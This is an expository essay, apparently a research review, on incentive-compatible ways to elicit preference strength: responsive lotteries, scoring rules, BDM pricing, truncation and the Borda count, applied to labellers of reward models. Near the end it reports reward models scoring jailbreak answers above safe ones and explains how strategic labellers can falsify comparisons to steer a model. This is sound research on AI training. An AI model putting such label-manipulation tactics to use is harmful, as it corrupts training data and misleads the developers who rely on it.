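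The organiser draws the largest circle that fits inside the triangle and allows only the lotteries on that circle. A rater wants the lottery that lies furthest in the direction of their preferences. Because the circle has no corners or flat sides, each direction has its own furthest point, so raters with different preferences want different lotteries. The rule calculates the direction from the ratings and picks the furthest point, so a sincere rater gets the lottery they would have chosen.

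A shape with corners can't elicit exact strengths, because the same corner is the furthest point for a range of directions. Giving raters their top-rated option amounts to using the corners of the triangle, so that rule reveals only their favourite.

With n options, the circle becomes a sphere in more dimensions. If x̄ is the average rating and s is the square root of the sum of the squared differences from it, option i wins with probability

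1/n + (xᵢ − x̄) / (s√(n(n − 1))).

For the medical answers, a sincere report gives chances of 57.7%, 40.8% and 1.5%, close to those under the quadratic rule.

Raters would gain by exaggerating if each option's chance were simply proportional to its rating. The sincere medical ratings would give the accurate answer a 59% chance and the vague one 41%, for an average value of 0.876, but a rater who reports 1, 0 and 0 gets the accurate answer for certain. Under this linear rule, moving chance from the vague answer to the accurate one always gains the rater 0.3 per unit, so they lower the vague answer's rating all the way to 0. Under the quadratic rule, the further the rater lowers x, the less they gain from lowering it more, because more of the chance taken from the vague answer goes to the dangerous one.

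Long lists of options weaken all of these rules. The spherical rule never gives any option more than a 2/n chance, so the favourite of ten options wins at most a fifth of the time. Feige and Tennenholtz also extend the quadratic rule to longer lists. With ten options, an error on one of the middle ratings reduces the rater's expected payoff by the square of the error divided by 90, whereas with three options the divisor is 6. Under the extended rule, the chances also change suddenly when a rating falls to exactly the level of the worst option, which could make a rater agonise over two almost identical reports. The spherical rule has no such jumps as long as the rater distinguishes at least two options.

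Feige and Tennenholtz think four is a good number of options. They imagine an interface with a slider for each option and a pie chart that shows how the chances change as the rater moves the sliders.

### Turning forecasting scores into lotteries

Proper scoring rules solve a similar problem for forecasts. They pay a forecaster based on the stated probabilities and the outcome, and the average payment is highest when the forecaster states their real beliefs. Under the quadratic score, also called the Brier score, a forecaster who gave each event j a probability xⱼ receives 2xᵢ − 1 − Σxⱼ² if event i happens.

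A forecaster finds the average payment by multiplying the payment for each event by its believed probability and adding up the results. A rater finds the average value of a lottery the same way, with each option's utility in place of the probability and its chance of winning in place of the payment. Feige and Tennenholtz use this similarity to convert between payment rules and lottery rules.

The method first rescales the utilities so that the worst is 0 and they sum to 1, like probabilities. The utilities of the medical answers become 0.59, 0.41 and 0. It then adds a constant to the payments so that none is negative, and scales them down so that their total never exceeds 1, which lets them serve as chances of winning.

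These chances may total less than 1, so the organiser gives the remainder to the lowest-rated option. That option is worth 0 to the rater, so its chance doesn't affect which report is best. Sharing the remainder equally among the options would cancel the squared term in the quadratic score and leave a linear rule, which rewards exaggeration. To stop the worst option from becoming more likely than a better one, the organiser gives every option except the lowest-rated a fixed chance of 1/n, where n is the number of options, and uses the converted score only for the last 1/n.

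The conversion needs a score with a lowest possible payment. The quadratic and spherical scores have one, but the logarithmic score does not. It pays the logarithm of the probability given to the event that happened, so the payment falls without limit as that probability approaches zero, and adding a constant cannot make every payment positive. A lottery cannot reproduce an unlimited fine, because the worst result of a lottery is that the rater gets the worst option for certain. Feige and Tennenholtz leave open whether the logarithmic score has some other simple conversion.

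### Random prices

Economists often measure preference strength in money. *Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (Becker, DeGroot and Marschak, 1964) introduced a procedure now widely used to elicit willingness to pay. A buyer states the most they would pay for an object, and a random draw then sets the price. If the price is no higher than the stated amount, the buyer gets the object at that price. Otherwise there is no sale.

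The stated amount determines whether the buyer gets the object, but not the price they pay. A buyer who overstates may have to pay more than the object is worth to them, and one who understates may miss a chance to buy it for less than it is worth to them. People who only say what they would pay, as in some language model training data, face neither risk.

*Explaining the BDM*, a guide for experimenters, presents the procedure as a list of choices between an object and an amount of money that rises from row to row. The person says where they would switch from the object to the money. The experimenter then picks one row at random and carries out the person's choice in it. Nobody can gain by misreporting where they would switch, as long as they never choose a gamble that is plainly worse than another.

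The rows can also offer chances instead of money. The organiser draws a number t between 0 and 1. If t is below x, the rater gets the middle option. Otherwise, the rater gets a gamble with a chance t of the best option and 1 − t of the worst. The quadratic lottery runs exactly this procedure a third of the time, gives the best option half the time, and gives the middle option the remaining sixth of the time.

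Those fixed shares are there because the rater decides which option to call the best. Without them, the rater of the medical answers could call the accurate answer the "middle" option, rate it 1 and receive it for certain.

Asking for chances may also produce more consistent answers than asking for prices. In a preference reversal, a person chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. *Response mode and stochastic choice together explain preference reversals* (Collins and James, 2015) found fewer reversals when people matched each gamble to an equally good chance of winning a prize than when they matched it to an equally good amount of money.

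### Do people state their exact values?

To test the random-price procedure, an experimenter needs to know the right answer. Späth (2023), in *The qualitative accuracy of the Becker-DeGroot-Marshak method*, gave 150 people in a laboratory a virtual object to keep or sell. Half would receive 60 units of experimental money for keeping it and the other half 30. Each person named a minimum selling price, and the computer drew a price between 0 and 100.

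Only 13.3% of the first group and 5.3% of the second named a price that maximised their earnings. Most asked for too much. The average price was 73 for the object worth 60 and 54 for the object worth 30.

Späth concludes that the procedure is accurate enough to compare objects, since people asked for more when the object was worth more. It was less accurate for preference strength. The real difference in value was 30 units, but the average prices differed by only 19. A researcher who took the prices at face value would get the order right but underestimate the gap by more than a third.

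The stakes were tiny, since each unit was worth one euro cent. A person who asked for 80, the most common price in that group, for the object worth 60 lost about 2 cents on average. Misunderstanding also seems to matter. People who spent longer reading the instructions were more likely to name the best price, although this is only a correlation.

In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, Cason and Plott used a card that people could exchange for $2. According to Späth, only 16.7% of their subjects stated a value of $2. Cason and Plott attribute the errors to a misunderstanding of the task rather than to unusual preferences. In *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) say the suspected mistake is that people think they will trade at the price they name, as in an ordinary auction. They broadly replicated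 the result, with 7.9% of answers correct according to Späth.

Späth also cites a field experiment in Uganda, however, in which about 86% of bids were rational. The low figures are not inevitable, and explaining the procedure better may help. But the range of possible prices seems to influence people when it shouldn't. *Payoff variance in preference elicitation with the BDM mechanism* (Palma, Drichoutis and Horlick, 2025), a plan for a new experiment, describes the evidence for this as overwhelming. An organiser who changes the highest price in the draw may change the strengths people report.

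### Letting one random rater decide for a group

A responsive lottery can also make a decision for a group. The organiser picks one rater at random, runs the lottery on that rater's ratings and applies the result to everyone. As with drawing a random ballot, no rater has a reason to adjust their ratings based on what others might report.

The drawback is that the group ignores almost all of its ratings. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2018) measures how much value this can lose. The paper sets each rater's worst option at 0 and best at 1, adds up the values for each option, and compares the average total under a truthful rule with the highest total available. A rule's score is the share of that highest total it achieves in the worst case. For three options and many raters, the paper reports the following results.

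| Rule | Worst-case share of the highest total |
|---|---|
| Any option at random | 0.333 |
| Favourite of a random rater | 0.5 |
| Quadratic lottery of a random rater | 0.618 |
| Best truthful rule that uses only rankings | between 0.616 and 0.641 |
| Random favourite 29% of the time, quadratic lottery 71% | above 0.660 |
| Any truthful rule that consults one random rater | at most 0.75 |
| Any truthful rule | below 0.94 |

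The mixture of random favourites and quadratic lotteries beats every truthful rule based on rankings, even those that count everybody's ranking. Using preference strength can therefore help a group even when the rule must give raters no reason to lie. But the proven improvement is small, from at most 0.641 to a little over 0.660, and applies only to the worst case.

An example with two raters shows why the limit is 0.75. Suppose both value option A at almost 1, but one likes B slightly more and the other likes C slightly more. A has a total value of almost 2, while B and C have 1 each. A truthful rule that consults one rater and treats the options alike can't give a second choice a better chance than a first choice, because the rater would then swap them in the report. So A wins at most half the time, and the average total is at most about 1.5 out of 2, or 0.75.

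For the limit of 0.94, Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen use three raters with these values:

| Rater | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Second | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

The totals are 2.3 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C. To achieve 94% of 2.3, a rule must choose A at least 54% of the time, which gives the first rater at most 0.838 on average. If the first rater instead reports almost 0 for A, B appears to have the highest total, and a rule that achieves 94% of it must choose B often enough to give the first rater at least 0.88. The first rater therefore gains by lying, so no truthful rule can reach 94% in both cases.

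The guarantees get much worse with more options. *Maximization of Relative Social Welfare on Truthful Cardinal Voting Schemes* (Lee, 2013) presents a truthful rule whose guarantee falls in proportion to m^(−2/3), where m is the number of options, so with eight times as many options the guarantee is about a quarter as high. The rule picks a random rater and uses only their ranking. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen had already proved that no truthful rule that relies on rankings, or consults one random rater, can have a guarantee that falls more slowly. For long lists, a lottery based on one rater's strengths therefore can't have a much better guarantee than a lottery based on one rater's ranking.

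### Rare checks in a large electorate

If raters assume that close results are very unlikely, a group can do much better. *Truth-revealing voting rules for large populations* (Núñez and Pivato, 2019) uses an ordinary rule, such as choosing the option with the highest total, almost every time. Occasionally, the organiser instead picks one voter and two options at random, and the group gets whichever of the two that voter ranked higher.

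A ballot can matter in a near-tie, and the checks add a second case, in which honesty is best. With 10,000 voters and a check in 1% of elections, each voter has a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome through a check. A voter who thinks a near-tie is much less likely than that should usually vote honestly.

The check offers gambles so that it can reveal strengths as well as rankings. One gamble might give a 60% chance of the accurate answer and a 40% chance of the dangerous one. If the chances come in steps of 0.1, a voter's ranking of all such gambles determines each utility to within about 0.1. Núñez and Pivato prove that as the electorate grows, the organiser can make the steps finer and the checks rarer, and can expect almost every voter to do best by reporting something very close to their real utilities. The result is then almost always what the ordinary rule would give with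 nearly sincere ballots.

This is consistent with the limit of 0.94, which applies to rules that are truthful whatever the other raters do. Núñez and Pivato's voters are honest because of what they believe about the others. They must hold the quite strong belief that the chance of a near-tie falls faster than 1/N as the number of voters, N, grows. That happens if each voter expects a clear leader in every two-way contest and thinks that the others vote independently. If a voter thinks two options are equally popular, the chance of a near-tie falls only as 1/√N, and the proof no longer works. The result also doesn't help a panel of five raters, where near-ties are common.

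### What the rater has to believe

The lotteries assume that raters judge a gamble by its average utility. Many people don't, especially when there is a small chance of something terrible. After a sincere report, the rater of the medical answers has a 1.5% chance of receiving the dangerous one. Suppose the rater treats this chance as more than 3%, and the chance of receiving the accurate answer as correspondingly lower. Reporting 1 for the vague answer then looks better than reporting 0.7, because it removes the danger. The reported strength therefore reflects both the rater's view of the answer and their fear of small risks.

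The list version of the random-price procedure is less demanding. According to *Explaining the BDM*, it requires raters to judge gambles by average utility only if they mentally combine the random choice of a row with any gamble inside it. A list of gambles can therefore get a cautious rater to honestly report the chance at which they would switch, but researchers can no longer treat that chance as a utility and average it with others.

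Raters may also regret a sincere report. Someone who draws the dangerous answer after reporting 0.7 knows that reporting 1 would have prevented it, and may report 1 next time. Feige and Tennenholtz suggest sometimes replacing the quadratic lottery with an equal chance of every option, so that no report can rule out the worst one. If the organiser does this a tenth of the time, the rater has less to regret, but the average value of a sincere report falls from 0.865 to 0.835.

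Finally, the rater has to believe that the prize will arrive. Feige and Tennenholtz use a single lottery partly because someone who has just received one good answer may not want a second. A labeller rates hundreds of prompts, so the obvious solution is to award a prize for only one prompt, picked at random, but this makes the incentive even weaker. With 200 prompts and $10 at stake in the lottery, an error of 0.1 on one prompt costs less than a hundredth of a cent.

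### What could a labeller win?

A labeller who rates medical answers for a stranger has no use for any of them, so a lottery over the answers offers no incentive. One solution is to let labellers ask their own questions and receive the winning answer. This works for everyday writing or coding tasks that a labeller needs to do. It can't cover every subject, and it measures how useful the answer is to the labeller, who may not notice a mistake in it.

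The prizes can also include cash. In an example from Feige and Tennenholtz, a company wants to give every employee a $100 gift certificate, but gets a discount only if almost all the certificates are for the same chain of stores. It picks a few employees and offers each a responsive lottery over four prizes: a certificate for one chain, a certificate for the other, $50 in cash and $100 in cash. Their ratings then determine which certificate everyone else receives. By including cash, the company can tell how much the certificates are worth to each employee it picked.

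The same idea could make a labeller's ratings comparable across prompts. Suppose every lottery includes a prize of nothing and a prize of $10, and the labeller rates these 0 and 1. A rating of 0.3 then means the answer is worth as much to the labeller as a 30% chance of $10, whatever the prompt. This prevents the rating gap caused by a spelling mistake from being scaled up to match the gap caused by dangerous medical advice. The method stops working if the labeller values an answer at more than $10 or less than nothing, because one end of the scale would then have to move.

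Cash can't replace the answers altogether, because if each answer came with a different bonus, labellers would rate the bonuses. The organiser could instead motivate labellers by promising to show users whichever answer wins the lottery. But this works only for labellers who care what users see, and they also have to consider what other raters and the developer will do.

Safety also limits the choice of prizes. Feige and Tennenholtz show that under any strictly truthful lottery, some reports give the worst option a chance of being drawn. A responsible company could not include dangerous medical advice as a prize, because a labeller might receive it. The company could instead make receiving no answer the worst prize, but then the lottery would not measure how much worse the dangerous answer is.

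## What should happen when a rater leaves options unrated or reaches the end of the scale?

The lotteries in the previous section need a complete report, but real raters skip options, stop early, or find that the scale has no mark for what they think. The fair-sounding rule that a form shouldn't penalise truncation could mean at least three things.

It could mean that the rater isn't penalised for leaving an option blank, so the organiser still counts the ratings they did give. Some elections don't meet this condition. In Australia, for example, some elections don't count incomplete ballots, according to *Partially Informed Elections* (2023).

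It could also mean that a rater who leaves options blank does as well as if they had rated everything sincerely, or that leaving options blank never gets the rater a better result than rating everything sincerely.

A flat fee meets all three conditions, because the rater is paid the same whatever they write. But as Azrieli, Chambers and Healy (2021) point out in *Constrained preference elicitation*, such a fee is only weakly incentive-compatible, so the organiser can't rely on the reports being truthful.

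### Why truncation has to cost something

A strictly truthful rule can't meet the condition of no loss. Under such a rule, two reports are equivalent only if a shift and a positive rescaling turn one into the other. Those changes can't turn (1, 0.7, 0) into (1, 0, 0), because they can't make two different numbers equal. The rater of the medical answers therefore loses something by truncating. Only a rater who really finds the vague answer as bad as the dangerous one loses nothing.

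If the middle option is worth u, setting it to 0 causes a loss of u²/6 under the quadratic lottery and u³/8 under the cubic one.

For comparison, Feige and Tennenholtz describe lotteries that use only the order of the options. Lower-ranked options have smaller chances of winning, and tied options share their chances equally. Suppose the best of three options wins with probability 2/3, the second with 1/3 and the worst never. A rater who leaves the lower two blank gives each a chance of 1/6 and loses u/6. If getting the best option instead of the worst is worth $10, the rater loses the following amounts by truncating.

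| True value of the middle option | Rank lottery | Quadratic lottery | Cubic lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16.7 cents | 1.7 cents | 0.1 cents |
| 0.3 | 50 cents | 15 cents | 3.4 cents |
| 0.5 | 83 cents | 42 cents | 16 cents |
| 0.7 | $1.17 | 82 cents | 43 cents |
| 0.9 | $1.50 | $1.35 | 91 cents |

Under the quadratic and cubic lotteries, a rater loses almost no money by leaving a weak preference unrated. Suppose the rater values the effort of rating the vague answer at 5 cents. A rater with a rough idea of u will then leave the answer blank if u is below about 0.17 under the quadratic lottery, but only if u is below 0.03 under the rank lottery.

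The rank lottery reveals only the order of a rater's preferences, but an organiser can mix it with the quadratic lottery, and the mixture is still strictly truthful. With an even mixture, leaving an option worth 0.1 unrated costs the rater 9 cents. But the rater can avoid most of that cost by writing 0.01, so the mixture mainly gives raters an incentive to order their weak preferences correctly, and little incentive to report their size accurately.

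Long lists further weaken the incentive to rate every option. Suppose a rater values ten options at even steps from 0 to 1 and rates only the favourite. Under the extended quadratic lottery, leaving the other nine blank costs the rater 28 cents in total. That is about a third of the cost of a single blank when there are three options and the middle one is worth 0.7.

If raters never lose anything by truncating, an incentive-compatible lottery can't use the middle rating at all. Suppose a truncated report gives the best option a chance b and the middle option a chance m. To a rater who values the middle option at u, that report is worth b + mu, which is a straight line when plotted against u. A report of 0.7 has its own line, and the two lines meet at u = 0.7 because a rater with that value loses nothing by truncating. If the lines crossed, a report of 0.7 would be worth more than a sincere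 report to raters just above or just below 0.7, and those raters would lie. The lines must therefore be the same, so a report of 0.7 gives every option the same chance as a blank does. The same holds for every rating between 0 and 1, so a designer who wants to learn preference strengths has to let raters lose something by hiding them.

### Asking for less

If rating every option is too much work, the designer can ask for partial information about a rater's ranking. Azrieli and colleagues study which questions of this kind can be paired with a lottery that makes the truthful answer strictly best for every rater with a given ranking, however strong their preferences.

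Asking for the top k options works if the designer fixes k in advance. The rater receives one of the named options, chosen at random with equal probability. A rater who must name two of the medical answers gets an average value of 0.85 by naming the accurate and vague ones, and replacing either with the dangerous one would lower that average. If raters could choose how many to name, this rater would name only the accurate answer and be certain to receive it.

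Asking raters for less information can make it impossible to give them a strict incentive to be truthful. Azrieli and colleagues show that no strictly truthful lottery over three options, X, Y and Z, exists for the question "Is X the best of these three, yes or no?" Raters who rank them X, Y, Z and care mostly about avoiding Z will truthfully say "yes" only if "yes" makes Z no more likely than "no" does. Raters who rank them Y, X, Z and also care mostly about avoiding Z will truthfully say "no" only if "no" makes Z no more likely than "yes" does. Both answers must therefore give Z the same chance. Swapping Y and Z in the argument shows that both must also give Y the same chance, and therefore X too, so the answer has no effect on the prize. The designer can avoid this problem by asking raters to name their favourite and giving them the option they name, which makes a truthful answer strictly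 best for them.

### When the scale is too short

Capping is a different problem because the rater is willing to report the full strength. Suppose the true strength is s, the scale runs from −c to c, and the rater's loss from reporting x is (x − s)². The quadratic lottery has a loss of this form, and so does the random-price procedure when every price in the range is equally likely.

The loss is smallest at x = s and grows steadily on either side. If s is on the scale, the best report is s. If s is above c, the loss keeps falling as x rises, so the rater reports c. If s is below −c, the rater reports −c.

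The scale therefore remains incentive-compatible, and the incentive is even stronger when s lies beyond the ends. When s is above c, reporting c − e instead of c, for a small positive e, adds 2(s − c)e + e² to the penalty. The same error adds only e² when s is on the scale.

Raters report any preference stronger than c, the end of the scale, as c. On a scale from −3 to 3, they report preferences with strengths of 2, 5 and 12 as 2, 3 and 3. The strongest preference is six times as strong as the weakest, but its reported strength is only one and a half times as large.

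The rater could preserve the proportions by dividing everything by 4 and reporting 0.5, 1.25 and 3. Those would be calibrated strengths, but the rater has an incentive not to report them, because their squared losses add up to about 97, compared with 85 for the capped reports. So before rating starts, the designer has to choose a unit in which the strongest preferences fit on the scale, even if that rounds more of the weak ones to zero.

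A rating at the end of the scale, c, means "c or more". Statistical methods can treat it that way, but they need an assumption about preference strengths beyond c.

### The truncation paradox

When several people decide together, one of them can get a better result by leaving options blank than by rating every option sincerely, which breaks the condition of no gain. Voting theorists call this the truncation paradox, in which voters get a result they prefer by submitting only the top part of their sincere ranking.

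Whether this can happen depends on how the organisers count blanks. In the Borda count, voters rank the options, each rank earns a fixed number of points (2, 1 and 0 when there are three options), and the option with the highest total wins. *To what extent does the model of processing sincere incomplete rankings affect …* (Kamwa, 2021) compares three ways of counting a ballot that leaves options out. Kamwa's later *Scoring Rules, Ballot Truncation, and the Truncation Paradox* adds a fourth, called round-down. The table shows the results of these methods for a voter who prefers the accurate answer (A) to the vague one (V), and V to the dangerous one (D), but ranks only A.

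| Counting model | A | V | D | A's lead over V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ballot, for comparison | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Pessimistic: blanks get nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Averaged: blanks share the unused points | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Optimistic: blanks get the next rank's points | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Round-down: ranked options get the lower scores | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Under the pessimistic and averaged models, truncating helps the voter if V is A's main rival, because it increases A's lead over V. Under the optimistic model, truncating can't help, because it never increases a preferred option's lead over a less preferred one.

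Kamwa calculated how often some group of voters could gain by truncating their ballots in a very large three-candidate election, assuming that every division of voters among the six possible rankings is equally likely. Under the Borda count, a group could gain 37.1% of the time with pessimistic counting, 17.8% with averaged counting and never with optimistic counting. These are only opportunities, which a group would need good information to use. Real electorates don't fit the equal-likelihood assumption, so the order of the three counting methods matters more than the exact percentages.

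The optimistic model is no longer immune if the count has several rounds. When the candidate with the lowest Borda score drops out and the other two face each other, Kamwa's figures are 6.0% for pessimistic, 4.9% for averaged and 4.8% for optimistic counting.

Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, recounted the ballots from Alaska's August 2022 special election to the US House of Representatives. Mary Peltola won under instant-runoff voting, but Nick Begich would have won under every version of the Borda count they tried. About 47,470 voters preferred Peltola to Begich and Begich to Sarah Palin.

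With points of 3, 2 and 1 and pessimistic counting, Begich leads Peltola by 46,072 points. Each of those voters could take 2 points from Begich by ranking only Peltola, so 23,037 of them could make Peltola win. Under averaged counting, each voter who ranked only Peltola would take just half a point from Begich and would give half a point to Palin. If all of them did this, Begich would stay ahead of Peltola, but by Fox and Bruyns's totals, Palin would overtake both and win, which is the result these voters liked least.

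### The modified Borda count

The modified Borda count gives 1 point to the last option a voter ranks, 2 to the one above it, and so on. Emerson (2013), in *The original Borda count and partial voting*, attributes this method to Jean-Charles de Borda. Many later versions give a first choice the full number of points no matter how few options the voter ranks. Emerson objects that this rewards voters for ranking only one option, and that if everyone does so, the count becomes an ordinary vote for a single favourite.

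Kamwa's later paper finds that the modified Borda count is immune to the truncation paradox, although round-down counting in general isn't. The table shows why the two findings are consistent. Because Borda points go down in equal steps, round-down and optimistic counting produce the same leads, and only the leads affect who wins. With points of 10, 8 and 0, a rater who ranks only A under round-down counting gives A 8 points and V none. A's lead over V grows from 2 to 8, so truncation can again help the rater.

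Fox and Bruyns object that the modified count treats voters unequally. With five candidates, a complete ballot gives 15 points in total, but one that ranks only three candidates gives 6. But these totals are a poor measure of influence. Under optimistic counting, the same three-candidate ballot gives 16 points, more than a complete ballot, yet it affects the result exactly as it does under the modified count.

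Their other, more serious objection is that a voter who wants to put their favourite as far ahead of the weaker candidates as possible has to rank every candidate. Fox and Bruyns mention a mayoral election with as many as 66 candidates, where voters could hardly have a real opinion about each one. Many would feel pressure to complete the ballot and would order the bottom of the list arbitrarily. A labeller with a long list of answers is in a similar position, and an arbitrary order does more harm than a blank if the reward model is trained on it as a real preference.

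### When a blank is the sincere answer

A voter may leave an option unmarked because it is no better than what they would get anyway. *Fully sincere voting* (Wolitzky, 2009) bases its definition of sincerity on this idea. Under a strongly sincere rule, adding a vote for an option helps a voter exactly when they prefer that option to the lottery they would face without the vote. Under a pairwise sincere rule, a voter with one vote to add always does better by giving it to the option they prefer. A fully sincere rule meets both conditions.

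The simplest fully sincere rule picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the votes. If there are already 10 votes, adding one for V gives a 10/11 chance of using the old lottery and a 1/11 chance of picking V directly. The extra vote helps exactly when V is better than the old lottery.

Wolitzky proves that, with three or more options, this is almost the only fully sincere rule that depends just on how many votes each option gets. The organiser may also add a fixed number of artificial votes at the start, divided among the options in any way.

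Mixing in a fixed lottery instead breaks strong sincerity. In Wolitzky's example, a voter values options a, b and c at 6, 5 and 0, and a has the only vote so far. The organiser uses vote shares half the time and otherwise picks one of the three options with equal probability. The chances of a, b and c are then 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which gives the voter an expected value of 4.83. Under strong sincerity, the voter should want to vote for b, because it is worth 5. But that vote changes the chances to 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, which lowers the expected value to 4.58. The chance of c stays at 1/6, so b's extra chance comes entirely from a.

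One artificial vote, split evenly among the three options, gives the same starting chances. Now a vote for b changes them to 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9, and the value rises to 4.89. The rater gains by voting sincerely because the extra chance for b comes partly from c.

Even fully sincere votes don't reveal preference strength. If voters may give each option up to ten votes and know how the others are voting, they do best by giving each option either ten or none. Which options get votes also depends on how the others vote. In another of Wolitzky's examples, one voter values four options at 5, 2, 0 and 0, and a second values them at 0, 0, 2 and 5. Each may approve as many options as they like. If the second voter approves only their favourite, the first does best by approving only their own, and both get 2.5 on average. If the second approves their top two, the first does best by also approving two,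 and both get 1.75 on average. The first voter therefore leaves the option worth 2 blank in one case and approves it in the other, although its value to them hasn't changed.

### What counts as sincere on a coarse scale?

Sometimes a form has no mark that matches the rater's preference. Endriss, Pini and colleagues, in *Preference Aggregation over Restricted Ballot Languages*, consider a voter who prefers A to B, B to C and C to D but can only approve or not approve each option. They propose three definitions of sincerity:

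- Minimal sincerity, like LeGrand's weak sincerity, forbids only reversing a preference. The voter may approve A, A and B, the top three, or all four, but not A and C without B.
- Qualitative sincerity also requires the ballot to show as much of the ranking as it can without losing any part it already shows. This rules out approving all four, which shows nothing.
- Quantitative sincerity requires the ballot to agree with the ranking on as many pairs as possible. Only approving A and B qualifies, because it separates four of the six pairs, while approving one or three options separates three.

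Endriss and colleagues call a rule strategyproof in a generalised sense if, however the others vote, a voter has a sincere ballot that serves them at least as well as any insincere one. Approval voting passes this test under minimal and qualitative sincerity, but not under quantitative sincerity. If A and B are tied for first place on the other ballots, a voter who prefers A to B does best by approving only A. Whether leaving out B is sincere or strategic therefore depends on the definition of sincerity. The test is also lenient when several options tie for the win, because it treats many sets of winners as incomparable.

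These definitions use only the order of the options. For preference strengths, a strictly truthful rule doesn't guarantee that the natural choice, the mark nearest to the true value, is the rater's best report. It guarantees only that the exact truth is best, and a coarse scale may not include it. Feige and Tennenholtz state that a report further from the truth may earn more than a closer one.

Under the cubic lottery, a rater's best report may not be the mark nearest the truth. Reporting x when the middle option is worth u gives a loss of (x − u)²(2x + u)/8. Suppose the scale has only the marks 0, 0.5 and 1, and u is 0.3. The loss is 0.0065 at the nearest mark, 0.5, but only 0.0034 at 0, so the rater does better by truncating. The quadratic lottery avoids this because its loss depends only on the distance between the report and the truth, so it is the better choice for a slider with few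 steps.

### Blank, tie, "cannot judge" or lowest rating?

Endriss and colleagues distinguish options that a voter finds equally good from options that the voter can't compare. A rating form should also record these separately, because they carry different information.

| Mark | What the rater means | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | Unknown: the rater may not have read the answer | Missing |
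| Tie | The answers are equally good | A gap of zero |
| "Cannot judge" | The rater read the answers but can't compare them | Missing, with the reason |
| Lowest rating | The answer is at or beyond the bottom of the scale | The end value, marked "or worse" |

Recording an unrated option as the lowest rating is the worst choice, because it can make an unread answer look as bad as a dangerous one. Recording it as a tie is also wrong, because it trains the reward model to treat two answers as equally good when nobody has compared them.

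A lottery still has to assign a chance of winning to any option the rater marks "cannot judge", and two obvious ways of doing this reward false claims of ignorance. If the organiser removes the option from the draw, the rater of the medical answers can say they can't judge the dangerous one. If they then receive their preferred answer from the remaining two, they get 1 instead of the 0.865 that a sincere report earns under the quadratic lottery. If the organiser instead gives the option a fixed one-third chance and the rest to the better of the other two, the rater can claim they can't judge the vague answer and get 0.9.

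When a rater leaves an option unrated, a safe solution is to use the lottery chances that some ordinary report would have produced. The rater could have made that report anyway, so claiming ignorance can never beat a sincere report. For example, the organiser can record "cannot judge" in the data but run the quadratic lottery as if the rater had given the option 0.5. With $10 at stake, a rater who values the vague answer at 0.7 loses about 7 cents by claiming to be unable to judge it. A rater who has no idea, and whose best guess is 0.5, loses nothing.

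This doesn't help with a contractor who has no stake in the prize and clicks "cannot judge" because it is quick. If the organiser removes the button, that contractor will click something else, probably "tie", and the false tie will enter the training data as a real judgment. It is better to keep the button and watch how often each rater uses it.

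## What happens when labellers care how the model turns out?

Some labellers care how the model turns out, unlike a contractor who clicks whatever is quickest. They may use the model themselves, hold strong political views, or work for a company that users will ask it about. Each label lets them influence how the model behaves, and a false label may bring it closer to what they want than a true one would.

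### Why reward learning resembles a Borda count

Labellers differ in income, politics and how they read their instructions, but a reward model is usually given only the prompt and the answer, and must give each answer one score for everybody. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call the missing information hidden context. They prove that ordinary Bradley–Terry training then ranks answers by Borda count, which here means the share of comparisons an answer wins against the other answers, averaged over all labellers. This gives the same order as the points system described earlier.

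The fitting step chooses rewards so that each answer's predicted wins match its recorded wins. A higher reward raises an answer's predicted wins against every rival, so the answer with more recorded wins must get the higher reward. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of answers appears equally often.

In one of the paper's examples, a college-admissions chatbot learns from students whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of the students come from richer families and lose 0.1 units of utility by reading about the grant, while the other 20% gain 1. Mentioning the grant raises average utility by 0.12, but 80% of the labels favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to omit it. If students reported their utilities and the developer fitted the reward model to those numbers by least squares, it would learn the averages. Siththaranjan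 and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. The order learned from comparisons matches the order of the averages when labellers differ only by random noise that is the same for every answer.

Hidden context can also be the question that labellers were answering. In one Anthropic dataset, labellers judged half the pairs for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher than a safe one on 52.4% of the prompts, the harmlessness model on 3.7%, and the combined model on 25.1%.

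The Borda count also gives labellers a reason to lie. Suppose five labellers compare every pair of medical answers. Three prefer the accurate answer to the vague one, two prefer the vague one, and all five put the dangerous one last. The accurate answer wins 60% of its comparisons with the vague one and all of those with the dangerous one, for an average of 80%. The vague answer averages 70%.

If the two supporters of the vague answer try to promote it by falsely labelling the dangerous answer as better than the accurate one, the accurate answer's average falls to 60% and the vague answer gets the highest reward. The dangerous answer's average also rises from 0 to 20%, so the reward model is trained to score it too highly.

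### How one labeller can steer the model

Kleine Buening and colleagues study k labellers who each label n pairs of outputs that the developer chose in advance. A known formula describes each output by d numbers, called features, such as accuracy and brevity. Each labeller gives every feature a weight, and an output's reward for that labeller is the weighted sum of its features. The developer wants the model with the highest average reward across labellers.

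The labellers submit only choices. A strategic labeller picks false weights and labels as if those were real.

Suppose one labeller cares only about accuracy and another only about brevity. A short answer scores ½ on both features, and a long answer scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on brevity. The short answer wins with a total of 1 against ¾, and the first labeller gets ½. If that labeller pretends to dislike brevity, with a weight of −1, the short answer's total falls to ½, so the long answer wins and the first labeller gets ¾.

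A labeller can do far more damage with a feature that nobody cares about. The numbers below adapt another example from Kleine Buening and colleagues.

| | Accuracy | Praise for a company | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer 2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.995 |

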